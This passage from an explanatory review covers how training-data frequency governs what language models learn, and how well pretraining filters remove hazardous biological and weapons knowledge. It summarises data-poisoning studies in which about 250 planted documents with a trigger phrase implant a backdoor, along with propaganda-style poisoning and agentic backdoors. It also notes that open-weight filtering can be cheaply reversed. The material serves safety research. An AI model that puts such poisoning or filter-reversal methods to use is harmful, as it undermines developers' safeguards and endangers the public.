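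Each appearance immediately made the facts in the passage more probable under the model. The gain then shrank as the model trained on other text, and every tenfold increase in the number of steps removed about the same share of the original gain. Gains therefore accumulate only if a fact reappears before the previous gain is gone. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval that allows this the learnability threshold. They suggest that a model never learns facts that appear less often, however long it trains. They extrapolated the threshold from the forgetting curves and didn't test facts at longer and longer intervals, so this is still a hypothesis.

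The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each appearance of a passage than the smaller model did, but having already trained on more text did not increase the gain. Reworded passages produced smaller gains at first than exact copies but were forgotten more slowly, so the final result was about the same.

A model may also fail to learn facts that appear very often. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed 320,000 invented biographies with web text and trained a model with 70 million parameters. When the biographies made up 20% of the data, the model learned almost none of their details, even after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. Accuracy began to rise steadily only when their share exceeded 30%. For a model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, accuracy rose from almost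 zero at a 30% share to 80% at a 40% share.

Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity. Storing a fact lowers the average loss only when the fact comes up, while storing a common pattern of web text lowers it more often. The best use of a small model's capacity may be to ignore the biographies entirely. As the model grows, the remaining patterns in the web text become less valuable, and at some point the biographies are worth storing. The theory gives the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact:

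threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

M is the model's capacity, and α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as capacity grows. In an experiment with biographies that appeared at different frequencies, the exponent was about 1.15, so a model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times rarer.

The figure of 3,000 appearances isn't a general rule. In Hubble, an 8-billion-parameter model learned details from biographies that appeared only 16 times. Gu and colleagues also expect less abrupt changes in real collections, because these mix easy and difficult facts. But their result is a warning to developers who test a filter on a small model. Even if that model learns nothing from the hazardous documents that remain, a larger model trained on the same data might.

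### Why 250 planted documents can be enough

In Hubble, the same number of copies had less effect in a larger collection. An experiment on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to change a model's behaviour, seems to contradict this. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Each planted document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

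The attack worked in models of every size tested with 250 planted documents, but failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

Larger models learn more from each example, which could have helped make up for the dilution. But model size can't be the whole explanation, because the attack worked about as well when the researchers trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text.

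The trigger probably matters more. It appears nowhere else in the training data, so ordinary text doesn't teach the model to follow it with anything different. When a model learns a fact about a chemical or an organism, everything else in the data about that subject can interfere. The 250 documents also all teach the same simple rule, while 250 documents on a hazardous subject might contain hundreds of different facts. And the rule requires hardly any new knowledge. In a second experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. The model could presumably write German already, so the planted documents only had to teach it when to switch. These explanations fit the results, but the experiments didn't test them separately.

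Planted text has a different effect when it contains no trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes models trained on planted discussions that favoured one of two things, such as competing products. In a 65-million-parameter model, preference for the favoured one rose by 3.0 percentage points when the discussions made up 0.001% of the tokens, 9.5 points at 0.01% and 18.6 points at 0.1%. Later training to follow instructions removed more of the effect in larger models. The number and share of planted documents rose together, so these figures can't show which mattered.

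Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents and whether any of these behaviours survive a chatbot's later training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that, after later training, a more complex behaviour planted at low rates appeared on at most 1.4% of prompts containing the trigger.

The figure of 250 shows that a developer can't dismiss a group of documents just because it makes up a tiny share of the data, but it isn't an estimate of how many hazardous documents would make a model dangerous.

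### Filtering before training

Several groups have removed text on a hazardous subject, or a stand-in for one, and trained models on what was left. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats. They listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their strict filter deleted every document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a classifier to check the flagged documents in the final stage of training and kept those classified as harmless. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens.

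To measure the effect, the researchers used a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so a model could score well above chance without knowing any biology. The researchers therefore also had the models judge each answer without seeing the others. In this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no clear loss of general abilities, including ordinary biology.

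Anthropic reported a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering this text out of the pretraining data lowered a model's accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on general knowledge, science, code and prose did not fall significantly. The two studies used different filters, models and questions, so their results don't show which filter was better.

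Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, deleted individual tokens instead of whole documents, because a harmless document can contain a hazardous passage. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 after document filtering. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering also did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

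The same approach works on models trained on proteins instead of text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly changed their predictions of other proteins.

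Both 2026 studies found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models of the same size is wider for larger models. This is compatible with the finding that larger models can learn rarer facts, because filtered models can still improve with size while the gap widens. Maiwald and colleagues tested how well models could predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the score rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. The filtered models probably improved by applying what they had learned from other proteins, which a filter for viral proteins does not remove.

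Filtering has drawbacks that these tests may not show. According to figures in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), the biology filter used by O'Brien and colleagues catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it removes are hazardous. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that with enough computation, models do best without any filter for text quality. That study didn't test safety filters, but it suggests that the harmless documents a filter removes have some value.

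### The 100 documents a filter misses

Suppose a collection of 500 million documents includes 10,000 on a hazardous subject, and a filter catches 99% of them. The remaining 100 make up about one in every 5 million documents. Whether a particular fact remains depends on how many documents contained it. In the table, each document has an assumed 1% chance of getting past the filter, independently of the others.

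| Documents with the fact before filtering | Average number left | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | more than 99.9% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% |

A filter this good removes most of the rare facts but leaves a few copies of the common ones. If a task requires five facts that each appeared in 100 different documents, each fact has a 63% chance of remaining in at least one document, so the chance that all five remain is 0.63⁵, or about 10%. If each appeared in 1,000 documents, all five almost certainly remain.

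A model won't necessarily learn a fact that remains in the data. BLOOM answered only a quarter of trivia questions that had about ten relevant documents in its training data, and most of the facts in this example would have fewer. But a larger model might learn a fact from fewer documents. If the relation that Gu and colleagues measured applied to hazardous facts, a model about 55 times as large could learn facts at a hundredth of the frequency, which would cancel the effect of the filter. The figure of 55 comes from invented biographies, however, and may not apply to them. Gu and colleagues also tested three families of public models on real facts, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how common each fact was. Larger models generally recalled rarer facts, but the size of the effect differed between families.

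The table's least realistic assumption is that the filter misses documents at random. A filter based on key terms tends to miss documents in other languages or with unusual vocabulary, and short passages within texts on other subjects. The 100 missed documents could all be about one narrow topic, in which case the filter would have caught 99% of the documents overall but none on that topic. *DETER* (2026), which combines filtering with training that suppresses a subject, notes that missed documents remain available for ordinary training, but it didn't test how much missed topics matter.

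The 99% figure may also be wrong. Anthropic's researchers had no labelled hazardous documents, so they tested their classifiers on artificial ones. A large language model with written instructions did best. But when they used it as a second check on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained without any filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that the artificial documents differed too much from real ones.

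The number of documents also doesn't show how many are duplicates or where they appear in training. A model might reproduce a document after being trained on a hundred copies of it, but retain little of each of a hundred different documents. Position in training can also matter, as it did in Hubble.

### Combining facts from different documents

A hazardous procedure may be dangerous only as a whole, with each part available in a harmless document. A filter that evaluates one document at a time would then keep all the parts. It would also keep the general science that might let a capable model work out a missing part.

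There is some evidence that models can combine information in this way. Small networks have combined handwritten characters that each appeared once in training, although only in simple sums. Chang and colleagues tested whether OLMo could complete sentences that required combining several statements from an invented passage. Training on the passage improved these completions less than it improved completions of sentences taken directly from the passage, but in most cases the model forgot the improvement more slowly. The statements were all in the same passage, so the test doesn't show that a model can combine facts from documents it trained on months apart.

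None of these experiments tested whether a model could assemble a hazardous procedure from facts it had learned separately. Researchers could study this safely by inventing a harmless procedure, placing each step in different documents and varying how many documents contain each step. They would need to repeat the experiment with models of several sizes, because a large model might succeed where a small one fails.

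### Whether being rare makes hazardous text safe

One view is that a few documents in a huge collection hardly matter. Models do poorly on facts that few documents cover, and they forget facts that rarely come up. The biology filter supports this view more directly. It reportedly caught 98% of the hazardous documents, which would leave 2% in the training data, and the model still did no better than chance on one version of the test.

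But that score is an average over 1,076 questions. If the model had learned the answers to 20 of them from the remaining documents and guessed the rest, its expected score would rise by only about 1.4 percentage points, which is about as large as the random variation in a test of this length. The result shows that the model had little knowledge of the subject as a whole, but it doesn't rule out that the model knew a few important facts.

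The other view is that a few documents can matter a great deal. Rathi and Radford warn that models that learn efficiently might learn from only a few mislabelled examples. They cite GPT-2, which picked up some basic French from occasional phrases in English documents. In Hubble, a single copy of an exam question sometimes improved a model's accuracy on it. This concern partly motivates the method in *Beyond Data Filtering*, which directs hazardous knowledge into certain parameters during training and then removes those parameters. Like memorization sinks, it is meant to work even when some of the relevant documents have no label.

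Research on atypical examples doesn't clearly support the second view, even though many hazardous documents are probably unlike most of the training data. Training on an atypical document can greatly improve a model's predictions of that document, but Zhang and colleagues found that the documents with the highest counterfactual memorization tended to have little influence on predictions of other documents. A high counterfactual memorization score therefore doesn't show that a model can explain what a document contains or apply it to a new problem. Privacy attacks that recognise atypical training data don't show this either.

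Protection also depends on who controls the model, because anyone can train an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, on the missing subject. The filtered biology models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, far longer than models with safeguards added after training. Even so, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone who already has suitable text could undo the filter for less than $100 in computation. Restoring what their own largest model had lost cost about $80.

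A model can also use hazardous information that it didn't learn in training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well on questions about a passage when the prompt included that passage and it contained the answer. If a dangerous document is easy to find online, a model with a search tool can read it even if the filter removed it from the training data. The researchers add that the model may offer limited extra help in such cases, because a person could run the same search.
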